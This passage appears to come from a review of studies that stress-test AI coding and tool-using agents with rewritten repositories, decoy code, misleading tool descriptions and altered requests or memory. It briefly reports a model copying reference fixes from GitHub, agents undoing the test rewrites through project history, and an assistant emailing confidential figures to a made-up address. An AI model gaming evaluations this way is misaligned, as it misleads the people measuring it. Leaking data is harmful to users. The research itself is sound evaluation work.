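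The hidden tests also call functions by name, so the tester has to keep those names unchanged, change them in the tests too, or show the agent new names and change them back in its patch.

An agent can search for the code it needs and run tests to catch its mistakes, which should make it more robust than a model that answers once. But it may also be able to undo the rewriting by restoring an earlier version from the project's history or downloading the original. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A robustness test with open network access could therefore measure performance on the original code instead of the rewritten code.

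### VDL: random variants of a repository

Mahmud and colleagues built VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for describing random rewrites. A VDL program specifies which transformations to apply, in which files and in how many places. Each run produces a different variant of the repository, so the tester knows exactly which distribution of variants a score averages over.

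The researchers wrote 14 transformations for Python. Nine change existing code, for example by swapping the branches of an `if` statement, renaming local variables, or splitting a piece of text in two. The other five add code that has no effect. Two of these copy a method name or phrase from the issue into dead code as a decoy, so that an agent searching for it also finds the wrong place. None of the transformations renames existing functions, classes or files, so the hidden tests work unchanged.

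The program used in the experiments creates each variant as follows:

1. Choose three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each one, draw a probability p between 0 and 1. Select every file that the reference patch edits, and each other source file with probability p.
3. In each selected file, rewrite 70% of the places where the transformation fits.
4. For the decoys, use up to five names or phrases from the issue, and select at most ten files for each.

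Without the limits on decoys, agents often noticed the strange code and reset the repository. The program does not search for damaging variants, so a deliberate attacker could lower the scores further.

To check the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one wherever it fit in three projects. All of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same results as before. Before giving a variant to an agent, they also ran the task's own tests on it and discarded it if any result had changed. Changes in behaviour that no test covers could still go undetected.

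The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5) each ran in two scaffolds, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE agent offers only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can pass work to helper agents. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants of it, for a total of 17,280 runs.

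Running each variant only once looks wasteful, but it gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs. If a tester spends R runs on a task, with K runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

Variance = (Kσ² + ν) / R

Here σ² is the variance in success rates between variants, and ν is the average variance between runs of the same variant. Suppose an agent resolves half of the variants 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Then σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. With 20 runs in total, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 10 percentage points for 20 variants run once each, and about 14 percentage points for four variants run five times each.

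Resolve rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, six of them by a statistically significant amount. On average, chance alone would produce fewer than one significant fall in 16, so at least some of the effects are probably real. However, Mahmud and colleagues note that their confidence intervals may be somewhat too narrow. A stricter method that is valid for any number of runs gives a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any fall they saw.

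That fall was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The averages over the four models were much smaller:

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Resolve rate, original code | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Verified | 89.1% | 1.25 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Verified | 81.2% | 1.65 |
| mini-SWE agent | SWE-bench Pro | 76.4% | 1.88 |
| OpenCode | SWE-bench Pro | 79.3% | 3.65 |

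Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler scaffold, mini-SWE agent, is more robust, but on SWE-bench Verified this depends on one model, Qwen, which lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent and 5.2 in OpenCode. The other three models lost an average of 1.6 points in mini-SWE agent and about 0.5 in OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, most of mini-SWE agent's average drop comes from Opus, and about two-thirds of Opus's drop comes from three tasks.

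The models' robustness ranking changed with the scaffold and the benchmark. Rewriting the repositories barely changed the models' ranking by resolve rate, so a leaderboard would not have shown the effect.

The researchers chose tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved, because an agent that fails the original task cannot do worse on a variant. The drops in performance would probably be smaller on the full benchmarks, which include many tasks that agents fail in both the original and the variant.

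A close reading of 20 runs showed several ways the rewriting interfered with the agents' work. In one run, Opus searched for a word from the issue and was misled by several decoys. In another, Kimi saw a unit test fail on code that contained a split piece of text, wrongly blamed the split, and submitted an incorrect patch. MiniMax found in a project's history that the latest commit had added the odd code, and reversed the change. Such a run tests the agent on the original code again, so the measured drops may understate the effect of the rewriting.

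### SchrodingerRepo: removing familiar names

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how much agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on the projects having been in the models' training data. They first gave each issue to a model piece by piece, with no access to the code, and checked whether its output contained details they had not yet revealed. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed signs of memorization, and for more than 18% the model could reproduce parts of the fix or its tests. The weaker signs include naming the right file, which a model trained on the project might do even if the task was not in its training data.

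Their tool, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change:

- A language model rewords the issue, and a second model checks that no requirement has gone missing.
- The tool gives files, functions and classes new names. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in other names.
- It reorders functions and classes within a file, as far as their dependencies allow.
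- A language model rewrites the code near the repair so that it looks different but behaves the same.

The repository's files keep their original names, but a translator replaces those names in everything the agent reads and restores them in the agent's commands before they run. This avoids breaking code that inspects itself, but a mistake by the translator may make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Chen and colleagues inspected 100 examples of each kind of change by hand. For the last two kinds, which affect only files or code that the reference patch touches, they also ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

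They ran the models in mini-SWE agent and averaged the results over three differently rewritten versions of each task. The table shows the resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified:

| What changes | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue text | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Order within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
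| Code near the repair | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most. For DeepSeek, it lowered the score as much as all four together. The score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, the largest drop in the study. Chen and colleagues tested this model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its result is not directly comparable with the others.

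They then tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 tasks created after its release, too new to have been in its training data. It resolved 17.27% of them with the rewriting and the same share without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that SchrodingerRepo removes familiar clues without making the tasks themselves harder.

### The Delft thesis: Java projects in Claude Code and Codex

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested two widely used agents on Java code. The agents were Claude Code, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex, run with GPT-5.1-codex. The 25 tasks came from two projects, a client for Google's cloud storage and a library that converts Java objects to and from JSON.

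Drăgoi's tool, CodeCocoon, renames classes, methods and variables in the files themselves, so it also has to rename them in the hidden tests. It does this in two passes:

1. Ask GPT-5 mini for plausible new names, apply them to the project, and save a list of old and new names. If every suggestion for a name is already in use, keep the old name.
2. Go back to the original project, add the hidden tests, and apply the saved list to everything.
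3. Compare the two renamed versions. The difference between them is the set of hidden tests with the right names.

GPT-5 mini then updates the names in the issue text. CodeCocoon doesn't change names that outside software might depend on, such as the name of a class that a database uses. It renamed about 900 items per task, but only in files that the reference patch edits and files closely connected to them.

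Each agent made ten attempts at each task in four versions: the original, one with new names, one that also had restructured loops and conditions, and one that had reordered methods as well. The score was the share of a task's tests that passed, and a patch that did not compile scored 0.

| Agent | Original | New names | Plus restructured code | Plus reordered methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.7 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 91.8 |
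| Codex | 87.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.7 |

None of these average differences was statistically significant. Claude Code did rank significantly higher on the version with all the changes than on the original in a separate test that compares only the order of the four scores. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code leads the agent to read more before editing. But most of Claude Code's gain came from producing fewer patches that did not compile. These fell from 4.1% of runs on the original code to between 1.6% and 2.8% on the altered versions, a difference of only three to six runs out of about 250. Among patches that compiled, every average score was within 0.3 points of the original.

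### Memorised repositories as an explanation

Two of these studies found losses and one did not. Memorisation could explain the difference if the losses came mainly from making well-known Python projects unfamiliar to the agents, and the agents were never very familiar with the two more specialised Java projects.

There is good evidence that models have memorised some of these tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified describes a Django task whose tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly stated that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for other kinds of coding work, reports that Anthropic excludes SWE-bench problems that show signs of memorisation from its headline scores.

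The comparison of old and new tasks could in principle show whether this memory explains the loss. An agent may do worse after the rewriting for several reasons:

- It no longer recognises a task whose repair it remembers.
- It no longer recognises a project it knows well.
- The new names are less helpful. `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries, even to someone who has never seen Django.
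- The translator makes mistakes.

A model cannot have memorized the repair for a task created after its training, but the other three reasons can still apply. If rewriting is harmless on new tasks, poor names and translation errors are unlikely to explain the loss on old ones. Comparing new and old tasks still cannot separate memory of a repair from familiarity with a project, because new tasks may come from old projects. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting caused more extra work in long-established, widely used projects, which suggests that familiarity with the project matters too.

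The evidence from the new tasks is also weak. A success rate of 17.27% is 19 of 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini lost about 24% of its successes, and the same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, or about 4 points. If results on the two versions differed for 10% of tasks, reliably detecting such a loss would require roughly 500 tasks with one run each. The new tasks were also much harder for this model, and the few it solved may have been those where the issue made the repair obvious regardless of the names. A better experiment would test whether rewriting lowers the success rate more on old tasks than on new tasks of similar difficulty from the same projects.

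Memorisation is a less convincing explanation for the losses that Mahmud and colleagues found. OpenAI found signs of memorisation much more rarely in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from SWE-bench Pro. If memorisation were the main cause, the losses should have been larger on SWE-bench Verified, but both scaffolds had larger average losses on SWE-bench Pro. VDL also keeps the names of functions, classes and files, so a model that remembered a project would still recognise it. Decoys and awkward code are more likely causes.

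*BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) estimated the effect of memory without rewriting repositories. It gave models the beginnings of distinctive lines from a project and counted how often they completed the lines exactly, which indicates whether the project was in the training data. It then checked whether a task's repair was still present in the project at the model's training cutoff. Excluding tasks that met both conditions reduced resolve rates by 40% for systems from 2023 and by 5% for systems from 2025. The remaining tasks may have been harder for other reasons, but the trend suggests that newer systems depend less on remembered repairs.

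### Strength of rewriting, language and scaffold

The studies also differ in how much they changed the code. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made more drastic changes to the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. It routed each import through a chain of four extra files, renamed the file that needed repair and placed similar-looking fake files nearby, and moved fixed values into separate data files. The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

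| Study | Language | Scaffold | Main changes | Effect on score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | Python | mini-SWE agent, OpenCode | Local edits and decoys, targeting about 7% of lines | Falls of up to 6.7 |
| Chen and colleagues | Python | mini-SWE agent | Names throughout the project | Falls of 6.0 to 14.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Python | mini-SWE agent | Imports, files and fixed values | Falls of 12.0 to 26.6 |
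| Drăgoi | Java | Claude Code, Codex | About 900 names, control flow, method order | From a fall of 0.3 to a gain of 2.6, in tests passed |

Among the Python studies, stronger rewriting went with larger losses, even for models from the same family. In mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with VDL's changes, while Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B lost 14.4 points with Li and colleagues' changes. The two experiments used different tasks, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

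A large loss under strong rewriting does not show that a model relied on memory, because the rewriting also makes the code harder to repair. On the original code, GPT-5 read only one file in 53.8% of the tasks it resolved. Li and colleagues' changes preserve the program's behavior, but any programmer, including one who had never seen the project, would have to open more files to understand the rewritten code.

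The strength of the changes explains the Delft result less easily, because renaming 900 items is a substantial change. One difference is that CodeCocoon chooses new names to fit what the code does, whereas SchrodingerRepo consistently replaces parts of names, which can make them less informative. Drăgoi also left distant files unchanged, so the agents could still recognise parts of the project.

Java itself may help agents because its compiler reports every name that does not exist. An agent that uses an old name from memory gets an error before any test runs. In Python, the same mistake may go unnoticed until that line runs. But no study applied the same changes in both languages, and the Java tasks came from only two projects.

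The scaffold is a weak explanation for the differences in loss. Claude Code and Codex have more elaborate tools than mini-SWE agent and showed no clear loss, but OpenCode also has more tools and lost more on average. Mini-SWE agent was used in both the study with the smallest Python losses and the study with the largest.

### What the Delft score could detect

Drăgoi attributes the lack of clear results partly to variation between runs. Codex's score on the same task varied by an average of 10.6 points from run to run. With ten runs per version and 24 usable tasks, this leaves an uncertainty of roughly one point in the average difference:

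10.6 × √(2/10) / √24 ≈ 1.0

The experiment could therefore have missed a drop of one or two points in the score it used, but it should have detected a 6-point drop.

The bigger problem is that Drăgoi measured the share of tests that pass, whereas most studies count a task as resolved only if every required test passes. Suppose a task has 200 tests, and 196 of them already pass before the repair. A patch that compiles but repairs nothing scores 98%. If rewriting the code made the agent fail in this way on an additional 6% of such tasks, the average score would fall by only 0.12 percentage points.

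The same problem affects the thesis's test for equivalence, which a task passes if the average scores on its original and altered versions are within 2.5 points of each other. With all the changes included, 19 of Claude Code's 25 tasks and 13 of Codex's 24 passed. In the example, an agent that always repaired the original and never repaired the altered version would pass too. The results are good evidence that the rewriting did not cause many more patches to break the build, but much weaker evidence that the agents resolved as many issues as before.

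### More work for the same success

An agent can keep searching until it finds the right code, so rewriting a repository may slow the agent down without making it fail. Chen and colleagues describe a Django task that took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the rewritten one, with the same final patch. Both runs count as successes under the experiment's limit of 250 actions per task, but the second would have failed under a limit of 200. A resolve rate therefore depends partly on how many actions the tester allows.

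Token use can grow much faster than the number of actions because the agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, 20 steps use 210,000 input tokens in total and 40 steps use 820,000. With all four of SchrodingerRepo's changes, DeepSeek's average number of actions rose from 46 to 100 and its input tokens from 1.0 million to 3.7 million. For both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini, more than 80% of the extra actions involved finding and understanding code rather than editing or testing it.

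Agents also did more work in cases where their success rate changed little or not at all. On the 110 new tasks, GPT-5.4 mini used 22% more input tokens to reach the same resolve rate. When Chen and colleagues asked agents questions about code instead of assigning them repairs, DeepSeek took 43% more actions, though its score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4.

Mahmud and colleagues compared costs using only successful runs, so that long failures would not distort the result. On SWE-bench Verified, costs rose for all eight combinations of model and scaffold, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. Some of the increase in cost came from reading the code that VDL had added. The number of steps can be a misleading measure of cost. Opus in mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the rewritten code, but it wrote more than twice as much in each, and its total cost rose by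 4%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose in OpenCode but hardly changed in mini-SWE agent.

In the Delft thesis, average costs stayed within 7% of the original. With all the changes applied, Claude Code read 15.7% more lines and Codex 14.3% more. Only Claude Code's increase was statistically significant, and it was based on the 13 tasks with complete records. It was also the only significant result among 18 comparisons of tool use, which is about what chance would produce. Costs varied too much to detect a small effect. On one altered task, ten runs of the same agent used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens and all got the same score.

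### Newer models

Much stronger models are now in use. On the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues measured resolve rates of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5, 99.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra. They removed the fixes from the projects' histories and blocked network access so that the agents could not look up the answers, but the models may still have memorized some of them. None of the four rewriting studies tested these models, and the newest Claude model in any of them was Sonnet 4.6.

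Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress, but they make robustness easier to test. A model that almost always succeeds varies little between runs, which makes a small loss easier to detect. By the calculation used for other pass-or-fail results, detecting a 3-point fall from 99.4% takes about 390 tasks in each condition with one run per task, compared with about 4,600 for the same fall from 60%. A rewritten copy of SWE-Bench Pro V2 would therefore be large enough to show whether the losses seen in 2025 and early 2026 models persist.

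## Altering the instructions, memory and tool descriptions of agents

A coding agent works mostly from code, but an agent that pays bills or books travel depends on other text. Besides the user's request, it may read the earlier conversation, notes saved from previous sessions, descriptions of its tools, and procedures such as a refund policy. Testers can alter one of these without changing the goal, then check whether the agent still reaches it.

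Suppose a library's agent has a `renew_loan` tool that takes a book's number and a new return date, and a reader asks to keep a book for another week. A tester could leave the title out of the request, put last year's renewal rules next to the current ones, save an outdated due date in the agent's memory, or give the wrong date format in the tool's description. The reader wants the same thing in every case, but the agent should not always respond in the same way. For example, if the title is missing, the agent should ask which book the reader means.

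### TAI3: requests that lead to wrong tool calls

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, described a method that alters the user's request. The published version of the paper calls it *TAI3*. The method adapts equivalence partitioning, in which testers divide a program's possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and try one value from each class. TAI3 applies this to the parameters of the agent's tools, such as the amount and date of a payment:

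1. **Divide.** From a tool's documentation, a language model lists classes of values for each parameter. The agent should use valid values, refuse or question invalid ones, and ask about missing or vague ones. A bill-paying tool with five parameters has 25 classes. For the payment date, they include 29 February in a leap year, the impossible date 30 February, and no date at all.
2. **Write a seed task.** The model turns each class into a simple everyday request.
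3. **Mutate.** The model rewrites the request to make a mistake more likely, and discards any version that it judges to have a different intent.
4. **Rank.** A small language model estimates which of the remaining versions are most likely to cause an error.
5. **Run.** The agent receives up to five of the top-ranked versions.
6. **Reuse.** If a version causes an error in a new way, TAI3 saves a short description of the trick, such as hesitating between two options. It later retrieves up to three saved tricks that suit the type of parameter.

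The ranking saves time, because an agent can take many seconds over each action. It uses the score

Score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁)

Here u′ is the rewritten request and I₁, I₂, … are the tokens of a statement of the original intent. For a ten-token statement, the score is about −1.1 if the small model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and about −6.9 if it gives each a probability of 0.5. TAI3 tries requests with lower scores earlier.

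An agent based on GPT-4o mini that controlled a smart lock made three errors of the kind the method is meant to find. When asked to let Tom in for an hour the next morning, it entered 29 February 2022, a date that does not exist. When asked for weekly access, which the lock did not support, it granted permanent access. When asked to let a guest in "tomorrow", it allowed access for the whole day without checking the hours.

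Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tool functions with 233 parameters, in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The baseline was a model that only reflected on why its previous rewrite had failed. The table shows the share of cases in which each method exposed at least one error within five attempts:

| Method | Valid values | Invalid values | Missing or vague values |
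|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection only | 55.6% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Reflection and ranking | 60.8% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| Reflection and saved tricks | 58.3% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| TAI3 | 63.5% | 62.4% | 64.3% |

TAI3 beat the baseline in all 45 combinations of field, model and type of value, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points (about 6 on average). Some of these gains are tiny. The logistics tools have 41 parameters, so a gain of 2.4 points there is one extra case.

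TAI3 searches for damaging wordings, so the percentages are not failure rates for everyday requests. Its ranking also favours requests whose intent a small model cannot work out, and some of these may no longer express the original intent. For example, one saved trick replaces a clear choice of travel class with vague words that suggest more comfort. The agent should then probably ask which class the user wants, although the original request called for a booking. Feng and colleagues show that the rewritten requests are about as predictable to a language model as ordinary text, but this does not show that the requests kept their meaning.

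The classes are useful even without the mutations, because they reveal gaps in existing tests. For one email tool, the 60 test cases in the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench cover only two of 18 valid classes and one of 15 invalid classes. But a language model generated the classes, so the coverage depends on how finely it divided the values.

The researchers also tried some of the mutated requests by hand on finished products. A user asked Proxy AI, a commercial assistant, to reply to Sarah's email with confidential financial projections. The assistant instead sent the figures in a new email to an address it had made up.

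### AgentPerturb: four sources and three kinds of change

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, altered the other texts too. They crossed four targets with three kinds of change, which gives 12 combinations. Their examples come from a coding task:

| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Leave out how long to keep cached data | Add an earlier request about something else | Name the branch `release` instead of `main` |
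| Procedure | Leave out a required approval | Keep an obsolete review process beside the current one | Say "merge before test" |
| Earlier context | Drop the error report needed for the diagnosis | Add a discussion of another project | Attribute a setting to the wrong module |
| Tool description | Hide a required argument | List the same operation under several names | Write `search-code` for `search_code` |

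The experiment used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents consists of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon consists of long tasks in everyday software, which an agent either passes or fails. Ten models, all in the Codex scaffold, attempted each task once in its original form and once in each of 12 altered versions. The table shows six of the models:

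| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

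The average score fell by 21.8% of its original value on APEX-Agents and by 26.4% on Toolathlon. In percentage points, the fall was larger on APEX-Agents (15.3, compared with 6.6 on Toolathlon) because the models solved far fewer Toolathlon tasks to begin with.

### Deleted information and recovery

Averaging over the three kinds of change mixes two different tests. Adding redundant information or a recognisable mistake, such as a misspelt tool name, tests invariance, because neither should affect the result. Removing necessary information tests whether the agent changes its behaviour as it should, since it will fail unless it recovers the information by searching for it or asking the user.

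Xu and colleagues adapted the grading to allow for this. A simulated user holds the missing fact and supplies it only if the agent asks. In one task, the agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The buyer is valued at 17.1 times earnings and the target at 4.5 times its earnings of 466 million dollars, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars. The alteration removed 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck. The agent neither looked it up nor asked for it. It reported 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million dollars, which is the price of the acquisition.

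The distinction matters most for Toolathlon, where removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change among the five models with separate scores for each combination. Much of the Toolathlon loss may therefore come from models failing to ask questions rather than from sensitivity to noise. On APEX-Agents, the losses were spread more evenly, and altered procedures and redundant text did the most harm.

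### What 25 tasks can support

All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both benchmarks, which is good evidence that the changes hurt performance. Comparisons between models are much less certain. GLM-5.2 had the largest relative loss on Toolathlon, 55.6%, but it had solved only four of the 25 original tasks. If it had solved one fewer or one more of them, its loss would have been 41% or 65%, respectively.

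The altered scores are based on 300 attempts per model and benchmark, but these cover only 25 tasks, each in 12 versions. If the intraclass correlation were 0.5, roughly the value for DeepSWE-preview, 300 attempts would provide about as much information as 46 different tasks. The 25 Toolathlon tasks were those of the benchmark's 79 for which all the runs finished within the computing budget, so they are not a random sample. GPT-5.6 Sol's original score of 34.0% is also puzzling, because no whole number of successes out of 25 gives that percentage.

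More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general capability index, but they lost 4.4% and 46.6% respectively on APEX-Agents. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which added noise to users' requests and tool results in three other benchmarks, also found no strong correlation between reasoning ability and robustness.

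Results for one model, Hunyuan-3-High, suggest that false tool descriptions are especially harmful. Replacing a description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, compared with 5.3 for removing a tool and 4.3 for adding a fake one. In one case, a file-reading tool was falsely described as able to open only certain types of file. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing tool is obvious, whereas a falsely described tool still runs and produces no error message. This is plausible, but the counts are very small. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four successes in 19 tests, and the other two drops are a net loss of one success each.

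Hunyuan-3-High also used 73% more tokens on average when it succeeded on an altered task. The median hardly changed, because a few runs that got stuck in loops accounted for most of the increase.

### An audit of 30 failures

Xu and colleagues read the transcripts of all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task and failed on an altered version. Of these, 27 contained no statement that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and two contained a passing doubt. In the last, the model concluded that it could not finish and stopped without asking the user. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was accepting a wrong value and using it in later steps.

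Because each version ran only once, some of these failures might have happened without any alteration. However, chance probably does not explain most of the 20 Toolathlon cases. The model solved seven original tasks, which have 84 altered versions. If it failed 20 of these, it passed 64, which equals its total number of passes across all 300 altered versions. It therefore seems to have failed all 216 altered versions of the 18 tasks it originally failed. If its results varied greatly by chance, it would have passed some of them.

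The ten APEX-Agents cases explain little of the loss on that benchmark. A fall of 41 points over 300 attempts equals 123 complete failures, so most of the loss must have come from work that earned partial credit. The audit also covers only failed runs, so it cannot show whether expressing doubt helps a model to recover.

### Misleading tools and training as a remedy

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested false tool information on a larger scale. They made 22 kinds of changes to 199 short tasks from five benchmarks, where each task requires the right tool call. They tested 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Rewording and typos lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for every model, and confusingly similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. On average, accuracy fell by about 40 points with misleading tool names, costs or speeds,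 and by about 30 when the first tool call returned an error.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Misleading tool information lowered the score of LoopTool's 8-billion-parameter version by 42.9 points and that of its 32-billion version by 50.9. The corresponding drops for Qwen3 were 40.9 and 36.6 points.

The 40-point fall needs careful interpretation, because many of these alterations change more than the tool information. In one example, the tester adds a second diary tool, `AddAgenda_1`, and a sentence in the user's request asking for a cost-effective option, which gives the agent a new condition to meet. In another, the correct tool `mutation_type.find` is renamed `mut_type.find`, and a decoy takes the old name. The grader counts only the new name as correct, although the user's request does not mention cost or speed. Unless the descriptions show which tool is right, a model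 has no good reason to prefer the renamed one. Changes of this second kind caused the largest falls in the group.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to train a more robust model. Engineers who train robots in simulation often vary friction, lighting and other conditions at random, so that the real world is less likely to be unfamiliar. This is known as domain randomization. The researchers applied it to ToolRL, a public recipe that rewards a model for choosing the right tool and arguments. They replaced about 4,000 ordinary training examples with altered ones and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. The table compares the two resulting models, each with 3 billion parameters:

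| Alteration | Fall with ordinary training (points) | Fall with altered training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and typos | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading names, costs and speeds | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Error on the first tool call | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Accuracy on the original tasks hardly changed (63.8% and 64.3%). The improvement on tool errors is surprising because the training examples contained no such errors. The retrained model gave up less often after an error, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to persist.

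Much of the improvement on misleading tools came from training on the same kinds of alteration. Accuracy on these alterations rose from 18.8% to 30.3% when the training data included them, but only to 23.0% when the researchers left them out. About a third of the gain therefore came from general robustness, and a new kind of misleading description could still lower accuracy substantially.

### U-Fuzz: changing the request or the memory

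Many agents save facts from earlier conversations and search them when a new request arrives. An agent can retrieve the wrong fact even when every saved fact is correct. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents U-Fuzz, a fuzzer built to find such failures. A fuzzer generates many test inputs and builds further tests from the ones that produced new behaviour.

U-Fuzz starts from a copy of the agent's memory and a question about it. It then changes either the question or the memory, never both in one step. Suppose the memory records that Emma lives in Chicago, where Bob lives, and who owns a project called Orion:

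| What changes | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" becomes "Where does Emma live?" | Still Chicago |
| Subject of the question | "Where does Bob live?" | Bob's home |
| Question without a stored answer | "What is Project Orion's budget code?" | The memory does not say |
| Update to the memory | Emma moves to Seattle | Seattle |
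| Deletion from the memory | Remove Emma's home | The memory does not say |
| Unrelated addition to the memory | Bob prefers skiing | Still Chicago |

Only two of the six changes should leave the answer alone, so an agent cannot pass by always repeating its first answer.

The fuzzer keeps a mutant for further changes if it made the agent retrieve a fact that no earlier test had reached, or produced a new ranking of facts. It does not use the record of which tests failed to guide this search. Meng and colleagues compared it with simpler methods on four memory systems. The table shows the average number of distinct failures found in 8,000 runs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations:

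| Method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Language model picks the likeliest failures | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Search for unreached facts only | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
| U-Fuzz, questions only | 33.0 | 57.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| U-Fuzz, memory only | 27.0 | 48.3 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| U-Fuzz, both | 45.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 |

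The search for unreached facts retrieved almost as much of the memory as U-Fuzz did (on Mem0, 59% against 62%) but found far fewer failures. As with neuron coverage, a test can reach much of the system without testing it well. Graphiti, which stores facts as a network of linked items, was the only system for which changing the memory worked better than changing the question.

The table counts some cases as failures even though the agent answered correctly. After an update, U-Fuzz reports a failure if the old fact ranks above the new one in the search results, whatever the agent then answers. Such a ranking is a warning sign, but users would not see an error if the answer is correct. In a separate experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fuzzer had access only to the final answers. It still found more failures than random changes or an unguided language model, but could not determine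 whether the agent had retrieved the wrong fact or misused the right one.

### Checking that an altered task is still solvable

U-Fuzz has the strictest check of the four methods, which is possible because its questions concern simple facts. Before running a mutant, it compares the person, attribute and time in the question with a record of what the conversation established. It confirms memory updates and deletions by checking the stored facts or the system's log. A language model may help with the wording and can reject a doubtful version, but its approval alone is not enough. U-Fuzz never checks a deletion by asking the agent whether it has forgotten the fact, because the check would then depend on the behaviour being tested.

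AgentPerturb's tasks are too varied for such a check. Instead, a language model that did not write the alteration has to confirm that only one target changed, the goal is the same, at least one route to the answer remains, and the task still runs. The benchmark's own automatic checks also run, if it has any. Judging whether a route remains can be almost as hard as solving the task. The goal can also change unnoticed. In the coding example that names the branch `release` instead of `main`, an agent that changes `release` has done what the request says.

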